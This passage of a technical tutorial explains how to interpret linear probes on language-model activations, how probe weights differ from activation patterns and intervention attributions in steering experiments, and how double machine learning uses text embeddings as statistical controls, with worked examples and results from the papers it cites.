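At the Bonferroni threshold of 4.37, this share is 0.5% in the birth-year probe and 0.002% in a probe on a million independent tokens.

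A confidence interval can show both whether a coefficient differs from zero and whether it is large enough to matter. Suppose the researcher decides in advance that a standardised coefficient below 0.05 is negligible, and a million tokens give an estimate of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.001. The 95% interval runs from 0.008 to 0.012. It excludes zero, so the coefficient is significant, but it lies entirely below 0.05, which is strong evidence that the coefficient is negligible.

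## From a probe's coefficients to what the network uses

A coefficient can be exactly right and still mislead a reader about where a network represents something. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate this with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up a signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

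$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best linear predictor of $s$ is $x_1 - x_2$, with weights of (1, −1). It recovers the signal without error, so more data would not change the weights. The second channel contains no signal, yet its weight equals the first channel's in magnitude. Its coefficient of −1 is correct because, among observations with the same $x_1$, a larger $x_2$ means that more of $x_1$ is disturbance and less is signal. Haufe and colleagues conclude that non-zero weights on both channels show only that at least one of them contains the signal. Similarly, a sentiment probe needs both embedding dimensions if one mixes sentiment with text length and the other encodes only length.

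An irrelevant channel can even get the larger weight. In a second example, two classes differ by 3 on the first channel and not at all on the second, and the noise in the two channels has a correlation of about −0.77. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Using both channels raises the score's correlation with the class label to 0.92, from 0.83 with the first channel alone.

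### Weights and activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an activation pattern, which comes from running the regression in reverse. Let $w$ be the probe's slopes, $w^\top x$ its score and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Regressing dimension $j$ on the score gives the slope

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x_j,\, w^\top x)}{\mathrm{var}(w^\top x)} = \frac{(\Sigma w)_j}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

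The denominator is the same for every dimension, so the pattern $a$ points along $\Sigma w$. If the signal has variance 1 and the disturbance has variance 4, independently of each other, the first example gives

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern is zero on the channel without signal. In the second example it is also proportional to (1, 0).

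For an OLS probe, the population weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(x, y)$, so $\Sigma w$ is $\mathrm{cov}(x, y)$, the covariance of each dimension with the target. Regressing each dimension on the target separately gives the same direction without fitting a probe. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* divides by the variance of the target instead of the variance of the score, which changes the pattern's length but not its direction.

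With a 0/1 label, a share $\pi$ of ones and class averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{cov}(x, y) = \pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The pattern of an OLS probe for a 0/1 label therefore points along the difference between the class averages, the difference-in-means direction.

| | Weights | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Target on all dimensions together | Each dimension on the score separately |
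| Meaning of entry $j$ | Change in the predicted target per unit of dimension $j$, with the others fixed | Average change in dimension $j$ per unit of the score, with the others free to vary |
| Purpose | Predicting the target from a new embedding | Finding the dimensions that vary with the target |
| Unique without full rank | No | Yes |
| After embeddings $x$ become $Ax$ | $A^{-\top}w$ | $Aa$ |

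Haufe and colleagues give a practical use for each vector. A brain–computer interface has to decode the signal accurately, so someone building one needs the weights. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because the weights could point to healthy tissue unrelated to the function in question.

The last row of the table matters to anyone who adds a probe's weights to an activation to try to change the model's behaviour. A pattern transforms as an embedding does, so adding it has the same effect in any coordinates. Weights transform differently, so the effect of adding them depends on the coordinates. If we record $x_2$ in units a tenth of the size, its weight changes from −1 to −0.1. Adding the weights then moves $x_2$ by −0.1 new units, or −0.01 old units, instead of the original −1.

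A pattern is still only a set of correlations. If positive and negative reviews differ in topic, dimensions that encode topic get large entries in the sentiment pattern, whether or not the network uses them to judge sentiment.

### How far apart the directions are in language models

The difference between weights and patterns is large in practice. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded hidden states while a model reasoned step by step, then copied each state into a second run that had to answer immediately. They labelled each state by whether the second run answered correctly, and trained logistic probes with a squared penalty to predict the label. Their 150 probes cover 25 tasks, three layers and two models.

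| Median cosine | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference in means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, least similar pair of refits | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Pattern, least similar pair of refits | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The value of 0.99 in the first row follows almost entirely from algebra. It would be exactly 1 for an OLS probe, and a penalised logistic probe evidently comes close. The second row gives the empirical finding that the weights lie more than 70 degrees from the direction along which the two classes differ. The last two rows compare five versions of each probe, each fitted with a different fifth of the questions left out. Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, so probes fitted to completely separate samples would probably have even less similar weights.

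Different methods can also find almost completely different directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting developer and user instructions, such as to reply in JSON and to reply in prose. They predicted from the last prompt token which instruction the model would follow. They compared the difference in means, the same difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, and a logistic probe.

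| Pair of directions | Average absolute cosine |
|---|---|
| Difference in means and covariance-adjusted difference | 0.022 |
| Difference in means and logistic probe | 0.069 |
| Covariance-adjusted difference and logistic probe | 0.296 |

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the first pair is barely closer than chance. The two methods may still have found the same concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the pattern of the covariance-adjusted direction is exactly the difference in means. The cosine between the covariance-adjusted direction and the difference in means can be tiny because the adjustment multiplies low-variance components by large numbers. If the largest component variance is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the cosine can be as low as $2\sqrt\kappa/(\kappa+1)$, which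 is 0.02 when $\kappa$ is 10,000.

The three directions also differed in accuracy. The two outcomes were equally common, and at their best layers the covariance-adjusted direction predicted 97% of them correctly, the logistic probe 92% and the difference in means 81%. A classifier given only the type and wording of the conflict reached 80%, so the difference in means added almost nothing to what could be predicted from the prompts alone.

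### Intervention attribution

Neither the weights nor the pattern measures what happens when someone changes the activation. Guo and colleagues define a quantity that does. Let $F(h)$ be an output of the model, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, as a function of the activation $h$. Let $\Delta(h)$ be an edit, the vector that an intervention adds to the activation. The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ contains the slope of the output in every direction at that activation. The intervention attribution is the average, over prompts, of the edit times the gradient:

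$$\alpha(\Delta) = E[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)]$$

For an edit of (0.1, 0) and two prompts with gradients of (2, 5) and (4, 1), the dot products are 0.2 and 0.4, so the attribution is their average, 0.3.

Steering adds the same vector to every activation. Ablation sets a sparse autoencoder feature to zero, so it changes the activation a lot where the feature is strongly active and not at all where the feature is inactive. For both interventions, one backward pass per prompt provides the gradients.

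### Why observed activations do not determine the attribution

Suppose a dataset has only two prompts, with activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. The functions $x_1$, $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $x_1 - 5x_2$ all fit these data perfectly. Adding 0.1 to the second dimension changes the output by 0, 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which function the network computes. All three functions give the same correlations, probe coefficients and significance test results on these two prompts.

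Guo and colleagues prove the general version. Let $V$ be the span of the differences between observed activations. If the average edit has any component outside $V$, the observations are compatible with every value of the attribution, positive or negative, unless a researcher restricts what kinds of function the network may compute. This is the rank problem again, since $n$ prompts give $V$ at most $n-1$ dimensions.

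Their own experiments illustrate the problem. They compare prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length, and no group has more than eleven prompts. Over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside $V$. A larger dataset can remove this obstacle. The 8,000 birth-year prompts, for example, span all 4,096 dimensions. But the slope at the observed points can still differ from the slope between them. For example, the functions $x$ and $x^3$ are equal at −1 and 1, but at both points $x$ has slope 1 and $x^3$ has slope 3. A researcher who has the network's weights can avoid both problems by computing the gradients.

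### Three reasons why a probe gives the wrong effect

To compare a probe with the attribution, Guo and colleagues multiply the probe's coefficient by the average change that the edit makes to the probe's input. This gives the probe-implied change $\rho(\Delta)$. They prove that its gap from the attribution always splits into three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

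For each term, they give an example in which that term is the only source of the gap. The last column shows the actual change in the output, averaged over prompts.

| Term | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe implies | Attribution | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | $h = -1$ or $1$ | $h^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | $h_1 = h_2$ in every prompt | $h_2$ | Add 1 to $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
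| Edit–gradient covariance | $h = 0$ or $2$ | $h^2/4$ | Set $h$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. In the first example, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, while the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

In the second example, the probe uses only $h_1$, which predicts the output perfectly because it always equals $h_2$. The network doesn't use $h_1$, so editing it doesn't change the output. This is omitted-variable bias, except that the probe's coefficient is compared with the network's gradient instead of the coefficient from a longer regression. Leaving features at earlier tokens out of a probe can cause the same bias.

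The edit–gradient covariance arises when an edit is largest where the network is most sensitive. In the third example, the edits are 0 and −2, and the gradients are 0 and 1 respectively. The average edit times the average gradient is −0.5, but the average of the products is −1. The probe happens to predict the actual change correctly. The attribution is twice the actual change because the gradient shrinks as $h$ falls towards zero.

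### When the coefficient equals the effect

Each term is zero under conditions that a researcher can partly check. The Stein residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activation. It is also zero, even for a nonlinear output, if the activations are jointly normal with a full-rank covariance matrix. For example, if $h$ is standard normal and the output is $h^3$, the regression slope $E[h^4]/E[h^2]$ and the average gradient $E[3h^2]$ both equal 3. In the first example, $h$ also has mean 0 and variance 1, but it takes only two values, and the slope is 1. Sparse autoencoder features don't meet the normality condition.

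The omitted-variable term is zero if the probe's inputs include every part of the activation that the network uses and the design matrix has full rank. For a probe with a single number as input, the term is zero if that number is uncorrelated with everything else in the activation. It is also zero if the edit moves the activation along the probe's pattern. In the second example, the pattern is (1, 1), and adding 1 to both dimensions raises the output by 1, as the probe predicts. The coefficient of a one-number probe therefore describes what happens when the rest of the activation changes along with that number as it usually does.

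Steering makes the same edit for every prompt, so the covariance between the edit and the gradient is zero. For ablation, the covariance is zero if the feature's strength is uncorrelated with the network's sensitivity to it.

When all three terms are zero, or cancel out, the coefficient equals the attribution. It also gives the edit's actual effect if the edit is small or the output is linear along the edit's path. A probe that predicts a token's logit from the normalised final hidden state satisfies all these conditions, because its coefficients are the network's output weights.

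The identity also assumes that the probe's target is the model's own output, apart from random noise. If the target is something else, such as a person's true year of birth, the regression no longer describes the network's computation, so even exact coefficients needn't predict any effect. The birth year directions that Emneby and colleagues found with OLS probes had almost no effect on the model's output.

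### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Gemma 2, each with one sparse autoencoder, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Their main probe measures the activation at the last prompt token along the direction of one feature. They used a feature-importance method to choose the features in the table below. Errors are in standard deviations of the log-probability of the correct answer.

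| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: attribution as a share of the coefficient (median) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| The same share if only sampling noise separated them | 23% | 8% | 7% | 17% |
| Ablation: gradient predicts the right sign | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablation: probe predicts the right sign | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Ablation: average error of the gradient | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
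| Ablation: average error of the probe | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The probe's coefficient was typically 20 to 40 times the attribution. Part of this gap is noise, because the groups of prompts were small. Even if every true coefficient equalled its attribution, noise alone would have produced a typical ratio between 4 and 15. The observed ratio was larger than that in every model, but the gap was individually significant for only 227 of 756 pairs of feature and task.

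The sign results also make the probe look worse than it is. Its success rate of 17% to 35% is below that of a coin toss because it predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive at the last token, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. In the 331 cases where the probe-implied change and the attribution for an ablation were both large enough to matter, their signs agreed 217 times, or about two thirds of the time. Giving the probe the average over all prompt positions removed almost all the zeros, but the probe still overstated the attribution, typically by a factor of 3 to 18, and disagreed with its sign in 16% to 54% of cases.

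In one example from Guo and colleagues, a feature with a strong statistical association has a weak effect. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that the importance method ranked first out of 39 raised this to 0.353. Ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes well. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, but a test on held-out prompts supports the same conclusion. In GPT-2, ablating sets of features chosen by attribution changed the log-probability by 0.47 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.013 for sets chosen by the size of their probe coefficients.

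These comparisons cover probes that read one number at a time. A full-rank OLS probe on the whole activation would have no omitted-variable term for other dimensions at the same token, but it would still have one for tokens it doesn't read, and its coefficients could be much noisier.

### Probe directions that do steer models

Steering along some probe directions changes a model's behaviour. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a logistic probe for each of four kinds of conflicting instruction and steered Llama-3.1-8B along the average of the four directions. The model followed the developer's instruction in 53% of its coherent responses, up from 13% without steering. The average direction worked better than any individual probe. At a lower steering strength, it reached 40%, compared with 11% to 26% for the individual probes and 16% for the covariance-adjusted direction, which separated the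 two outcomes best.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the relation between prediction and steering more systematically. They constructed a series of directions that runs from a covariance-adjusted one to the difference in means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance matrix within classes. A small $\lambda$ gives the covariance-adjusted direction, and a very large one gives the difference in means. The comparison used steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could do better just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best probe direction differed from the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference in means.

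How much this matters depends on the concept. For sentiment, the best probe had 99% to 111% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For truthfulness, it had only 21% to 64%. A good probe can therefore steer the model, but its accuracy doesn't measure how well it will do so.

A difference-in-means direction is not guaranteed to be one the network uses either. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a direction for each question by taking the average of its successful states and subtracting half the average of its failed ones. Turning the model's hidden state to point along this direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even though the stable patterns show that successful and failed states differ consistently across a task.

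### What interventions can get wrong

An intervention can also mislead, because it may create activations that no text produces. In the example where $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, adding 1 to $h_1$ alone does this. The network's response to such activations may reveal little about how it processes ordinary text. In one setting that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried, automatic checks scored the model as following the developer's instruction 28% of the time, twice the normal rate, but 98.3% of the responses just repeated the same words over and over. They therefore counted only coherent responses in their main results.

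Random directions are a useful control. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer. On questions where the models were wrong and uncertain, this raised the rate of these admissions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction that disturbed neutral text by the same amount raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so some of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model. Even a clear advantage over random directions shows only that the direction can influence the output, not that the network relies on it when nobody intervenes.

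Gradients have a different weakness because they describe only small changes. Guo and colleagues found the closest agreement between attribution and actual steering, with the same sign in all 380 cases, for edits that typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. When they moved an activation by as much as a feature's largest observed value, the attribution still had the right sign for at least 93% of features. At five times that distance, the attribution was off by more than half for most of the features the importance method had chosen.

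A gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. If the output rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays constant, the gradient at an activation of 5 is zero, but ablating the feature lowers the output to its minimum. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend testing large edits directly, at the size a researcher intends to use.

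## Testing one variable while embeddings serve as controls

Sometimes a researcher wants to test one named variable and needs the embedding only to adjust for the rest of the text. For example, they might test whether online jobs with a higher posted reward fill sooner than other jobs with similar descriptions. They would interpret only the coefficient on the reward. Valid inference is easier here than for a probe's coefficients because the researcher tests one coefficient chosen in advance instead of thousands, and its meaning doesn't depend on the embedding's axes.

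### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

Suppose we regress a target $y$ on a variable $d$ and an embedding. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, we get the same coefficient on $d$ if we regress $y$ and $d$ separately on the embedding and then regress the residuals of $y$ on the residuals of $d$.

In this example, raters score four chatbot answers, $d$ is the number of examples in each answer, and the embedding has one dimension, $h$:

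| Answer | $h$ | $d$ | $y$ | Residual of $d$ | Residual of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The slope between the residuals is 1, so among answers with the same embedding, each extra example goes with a score one point higher. Regressing $y$ on $d$ alone gives a slope of 2 because answers with $h = 1$ have both more examples and higher scores.

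To prove the theorem, write the full regression as $y_i = \hat\beta d_i + h_i^\top\hat\gamma + e_i$, where $h_i$ includes a 1 for the intercept, and let $r_i$ be the residual of $d_i$. Multiply by $r_i$ and sum over the examples. The embedding term vanishes because the residuals $r_i$ are uncorrelated with every embedding dimension. The term with $e_i$ vanishes too, because $r_i$ is a combination of $d_i$ and the embedding, and the normal equations make $e_i$ uncorrelated with both. This leaves $\sum r_i y_i = \hat\beta \sum r_i d_i = \hat\beta\sum r_i^2$, so

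$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i r_i y_i}{\sum_i r_i^2}$$

The embedding affects this formula only through its prediction of $d$. Therefore, $\hat\beta$ is not affected by a change in the embedding's coordinates or by an exact dependence among its dimensions, such as the one LayerNorm creates.

As with any collinear regressor, the standard error of the coefficient on $d$ grows with the share of the variance of $d$ that the embedding explains. If the embedding explains all of it, the coefficient cannot be estimated. The embedding is likely to explain much or all of the variance when $d$ is a property of the text, such as its length, so the design works best for variables recorded outside the text, such as a price or a reward.

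Software that runs only the last regression reports a standard error that is too small, because its degrees of freedom don't account for the coefficients fitted in the first two regressions.

### Double machine learning

OLS requires more texts than dimensions and a linear relation between the embedding and the target. Double machine learning (DML), which Chernozhukov and co-authors introduced in 2018, drops both requirements. It keeps the residual-on-residual regression but allows any prediction method, such as ridge regression, boosted trees or a neural network. It assumes that

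$$y = \theta d + g(\text{text}) + \varepsilon$$

where $g$ can be any function and $\varepsilon$ averages zero given $d$ and the text. With 10,000 texts, the steps are as follows.

1. Split the texts into five folds of 2,000, keeping related texts in the same fold.
2. For each fold, use the other 8,000 texts to fit one model that predicts $y$ from the embedding and another that predicts $d$ from the embedding.
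3. Apply both models to the held-out fold and subtract the predictions, which gives the residuals $\tilde y_i$ and $\tilde d_i$.
4. Pool the residuals from all five folds and regress $\tilde y$ on $\tilde d$.

The estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde d_i\,\tilde y_i}{\sum_i \tilde d_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{se}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \tilde d_i^2\,(\tilde y_i - \hat\theta\tilde d_i)^2}}{\sum_i \tilde d_i^2}$$

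This standard error allows for unequal error variances. If the texts come in clusters, we add up $\tilde d_i(\tilde y_i - \hat\theta\tilde d_i)$ within each cluster before squaring. The estimate depends somewhat on which texts fall into which folds, so researchers often repeat the procedure with new splits and take the median.

Predicting on held-out folds matters because a flexible model's residuals on its own training texts would depend on the errors that the final regression treats as noise.

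### Why the two prediction errors multiply

Let $a$ be the error in predicting $y$, meaning the true average of $y$ at an embedding minus the prediction, and let $b$ be the same for $d$. Suppose for now that the embedding captures everything relevant in the text. Because the models come from other folds, $a$ and $b$ are unrelated to the noise in the held-out texts. The terms that contain only one of them therefore average out, and the bias in large samples is

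$$\frac{E[ab] - \theta E[b^2]}{E[\tilde d^2]}$$

Every term in the numerator is a product of two errors. If $\theta$ is zero, the residuals have variance 1, and both errors have a typical size of 0.1, then the bias is at most 0.01. If we instead adjusted only $y$ for the text, by subtracting an estimate of $g$ with a typical error of 0.1, and regressed the result on $d$, the bias could be as large as 0.1.

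The standard error of $\hat\theta$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. The bias shrinks faster than that if both prediction errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is the usual rate condition for DML. For 10,000 texts, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01, so the predictions can be ten times less precise than the estimate of $\theta$.

Predictions from high-dimensional embeddings can still fail to meet this requirement. In the birth-year data of Emneby and colleagues, about 0.14 of ridge regression's held-out loss was avoidable, so its typical prediction error was about 0.38. For 8,000 texts, $n^{-1/4}$ is only 0.11. If a researcher used these embeddings as controls and predicted $d$ equally badly, the bias could reach 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.01. The bias would be that large only if the two errors were perfectly aligned, but the researcher couldn't rule this out from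 the output.

Unlike double machine learning (DML), OLS on $d$ and all the embedding dimensions together does not require prediction errors to shrink at a certain rate as the number of texts grows. If the relation is linear and there are more texts than dimensions, the OLS coefficient on $d$ is unbiased even if the embedding predicts poorly on new texts. DML is the better choice when the relation is nonlinear or texts are scarce, but only if its predictions are good.

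### Noise in an embedding that stands for content

Researchers use embeddings as controls for two purposes. Some study the network itself and control for an activation, such as the hidden state at layer 8. They observe this activation exactly, because it is the vector that the network computes. Others use an embedding to represent the content of a text, such as what a job involves. The embedding is only an estimate of that content, so whatever it omits or distorts can bias the result.

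The simplest case is a regression on one noisy variable. Suppose $y = \beta x + \varepsilon$, but we observe $\hat x = x + \eta$, where the noise $\eta$ is unrelated to $x$ and $\varepsilon$. The slope of $y$ on $\hat x$ approaches

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\hat x, y)}{\mathrm{var}(\hat x)} = \beta\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\eta^2}$$

because the noise adds to the variance in the denominator but not to the covariance. This shrinkage towards zero is called attenuation. If $x$ has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the slope is 20% too small in any large sample.

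When a control variable is noisy, the error can bias the coefficient of the variable being tested. Suppose $y = \theta d + x + \varepsilon$ and $d = x + v$, where $x$ and $v$ are independent with variance 1. Leaving out $x$ biases the coefficient of $d$ by 0.5. Controlling for a noisy measurement $\hat x$, with 80% of its variance coming from $x$, removes only two thirds of that bias, so a true effect of zero would still be estimated as about 0.17.

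### Information that the embedding discards

An embedding can also leave out part of the text altogether. Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, show that the resulting bias is again an average product of two errors. Let $m_z$ be the average of $d$ given the full text and $m_h$ its average given only the embedding, and define $g_z$ and $g_h$ in the same way for the text's contribution to $y$. For the coefficient $\theta$, their reasoning gives

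$$\text{bias} = \frac{E[(m_z - m_h)(g_z - g_h)]}{E[(d - m_h)^2]}$$

The bias in the estimated effect of $d$ is zero if the embedding preserves everything that predicts either $d$ or $y$, even if it predicts the other poorly. The bias is large when the embedding loses information that affects both. For example, colour variants of a cardigan sold online differ in price and probably in demand, so an embedding that doesn't fully capture colour biases the estimated effect of price.

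This bias would remain even with unlimited data, because DML estimates the effect of $d$ given the embedding. Its confidence interval is valid for that effect, but nobody can reliably check from the embeddings alone whether it is also the effect given the full text. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis. The researcher assumes what shares of the remaining variation in $y$ and in $d$ the lost information would explain, then calculates how far the estimate could move.

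If a researcher fine-tunes the embedding or chooses among several using the same data as the final estimate, the estimated quantity depends on the sample, which is a further problem. Tuning only to predict $y$ accurately is also a mistake, because it reduces just one of the two errors that are multiplied together. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues propose three ways to keep inference valid and test them on clothes and shoes sold on Amazon. They regress changes in sales rank on changes in log price, using 186,335 weekly price changes for 7,725 products.

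| Approach | When the researcher tunes the embedding | What it requires | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-menu fine-tuning | Within each training fold, separately for $y$ and $d$, from a menu fixed in advance | Predictions approach the best that the whole menu can express, fast enough for the product of errors to be negligible | −1.129 (0.018) |
| Joint-loss tuning | Within each training fold, one embedding for both | Accurate predictions given each fold's embedding, and fitted models that settle down at any speed | −1.129 (0.019) |
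| Double representation selection | On a separate sample, one embedding for $y$ and one for $d$, then frozen | Nothing from the tuning, but the final estimate uses fewer data | −1.146 (0.022) |

A 1% price increase goes with a fall of about 1.1% in the sales-rank index, which the paper converts to a demand elasticity of about −1.9. Without tuning, seven combinations of text, images and product attributes gave estimates between −1.137 and −1.167. This agreement is weak evidence against bias, because all seven may lack the same information.

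Demand stops being elastic at −0.605 on this scale. In the worst case in their sensitivity analysis, omitted information would have to account for 13.2% of both shares to move the estimate that far. The images and attributes accounted for only 0.2% and 1.8% when they were removed from the full set of controls, so omitted information would have to be about 20 times as strong. But images and attributes are mostly fixed descriptions of a product, and the regression on changes has already removed fixed differences between products. A promotion that cuts the price and raises sales in the same week is a more plausible confounder, and removing images reveals little about its strength.

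### Transferability from pretraining

Most researchers download an embedding model that someone else trained on another task. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (Shimizu, 2026) examines when embeddings from such models can serve as controls. Pretraining identifies an embedding at best up to an invertible linear map, because we can insert any invertible matrix after the last hidden layer, and its inverse before the output, without changing any output.

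Shimizu's central condition, transferability, is that every embedding that does almost as well at the pretraining task also does almost as well at predicting $y$ and $d$. Suppose an embedding has three dimensions and the pretraining outputs depend only on the first two. Another network could fill the third dimension with noise and perform equally well in pretraining, but its embedding would be useless for predicting a target that depends on the original third dimension.

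For linear outputs, the condition requires the target's coefficient vector to be a linear combination of the pretraining outputs' coefficient vectors. A pretraining task with few outputs can't guarantee this for every target. The image model VGG19 separates 1,000 classes using 4,096 dimensions, so some directions in its embedding affect no class score. BERT Large predicts about 30,000 tokens from 1,024 dimensions, so it has enough outputs to cover every direction. The pretraining data must also include texts like those in the study, which Shimizu calls a strong assumption for text and images.

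The case is weaker for earlier layers, because later layers can undo nonlinear differences between embeddings. One network might store $|z|$ and another $z+1$, with $z$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the task depends on $|z|$, the second network's later layers can compute it from $z+1$. But a linear model fitted to $z+1$ explains none of the variance of $|z|$. Shimizu therefore prefers the last hidden layer when there is no other reason to choose a particular layer.

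In simulations, Shimizu varied how strongly the pretraining task depended on the two embedding components that confound $d$ and $y$. The table gives the range of results over nine prediction methods. Coverage is how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true effect. The last two columns are for a test of transferability at the 5% level.

| Signal in pretraining | Coverage, 5,000 texts | Coverage, 10,000 texts | Test rejects, 5,000 texts | Test rejects, 10,000 texts |
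|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 92–95% | 90–96% | 2–4% | 2–3% |
| About a tenth | 12–59% | 2–17% | 9–32% | 26–61% |
| None | 0–5% | 0–0.3% | 16–34% | 45–66% |

With a weak signal, doubling the data made coverage worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

The test compares embeddings from several pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed. If transferability holds, the embeddings should all give the same $\theta$ apart from sampling error. The researcher fits the prediction models on one part of the data and estimates $\theta$ on two other parts. The test statistic is the largest standardised difference between estimates from different embeddings on different estimation parts. If both estimates used the same part, most of the sampling noise would cancel, and there would be no known scale for judging the difference. A bootstrap that randomly reweights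 the texts provides the threshold without refitting any model.

Passing the test is only weak evidence of transferability, although a rejection is evidence against it. Even with 10,000 texts, the test missed the problem 34% to 55% of the time when the intervals almost never contained the true effect. Embeddings from different seeds may all discard the same information, which makes the estimates agree on the same wrong value.

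### Ridge, lasso and the Mechanical Turk estimates

Shimizu recommends ridge over lasso for the predictions, because lasso depends on the choice of axes. Sparsity in one version of the embedding is no reason to expect it in the version that a particular training run produced. In a simulation with 200 dimensions and 2,000 texts, replacing the true embedding with a learned one reduced the coverage of lasso-based intervals from 92% to 84%. Coverage stayed at 95% for ridge and at 93 to 94% for OLS. Rescaling the embedding does change ridge's predictions, so Shimizu's theory for ridge restricts how unevenly the pretraining outputs can weight different directions.

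The application uses data that Dube and co-authors collected from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people post small paid tasks. It covers 258,352 groups of tasks from 24,923 requesters. The outcome is the log of how long a posting stayed up, and the variable of interest is the log of its reward. The original study controlled for 611 variables, most of which described the text through word counts, topics and similar features. Shimizu replaced the text features with BERT embeddings and tried twelve prediction methods. Some of the results, with R² measured on held-out requesters, are:

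| Text controls | Prediction method | R² for duration | R² for reward | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | OLS | −16.5 | −15.3 | 0.02 (1.19) |
| Original | Boosted trees | 0.85 | 0.33 | −0.042 (0.034) |
| BERT Base, token average | Ridge | 0.14 | 0.31 | −0.18 (0.16) |
| BERT Base, token average | Random forest | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.11 (0.22) |
| BERT Base, token average | Boosted trees | 0.86 | 0.41 | −0.037 (0.018) |

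An estimate of −0.037 means that doubling the reward shortens a posting by about 2.6%. Workers would therefore respond very little to pay, and requesters would have considerable power to set it. The evidence that the effect differs from zero is modest. Three versions of boosted trees on these embeddings gave −0.037, −0.037 and −0.033, with p-values of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.12.

The prediction method mattered more than the choice of text controls. The random forest's R² for duration is 0.81 below that of the boosted trees, so its predictions must miss the true average by at least 0.9 standard deviations. That is far above $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.04 here, so the forest's estimate can't be trusted. The boosted trees' error is unknown, because even a perfect prediction would leave some variance unexplained. Boosted trees split on one coordinate at a time, so they depend on the choice of axes, as lasso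 does, but here they predicted duration far better than ridge.

Shimizu kept all postings by one requester in the same fold. The original study had assigned postings to folds individually, and Shimizu suggests that overfitting to requesters may explain the very small p-values from such splits.

### When a language model supplies the variable itself

In many studies the variable of interest is a model's output, such as a score for the political slant of an article. Noise in the score then directly shrinks its coefficient toward zero. Ludwig and colleagues' correction for labelling mistakes needs a sample with trusted human labels, but two other methods don't.

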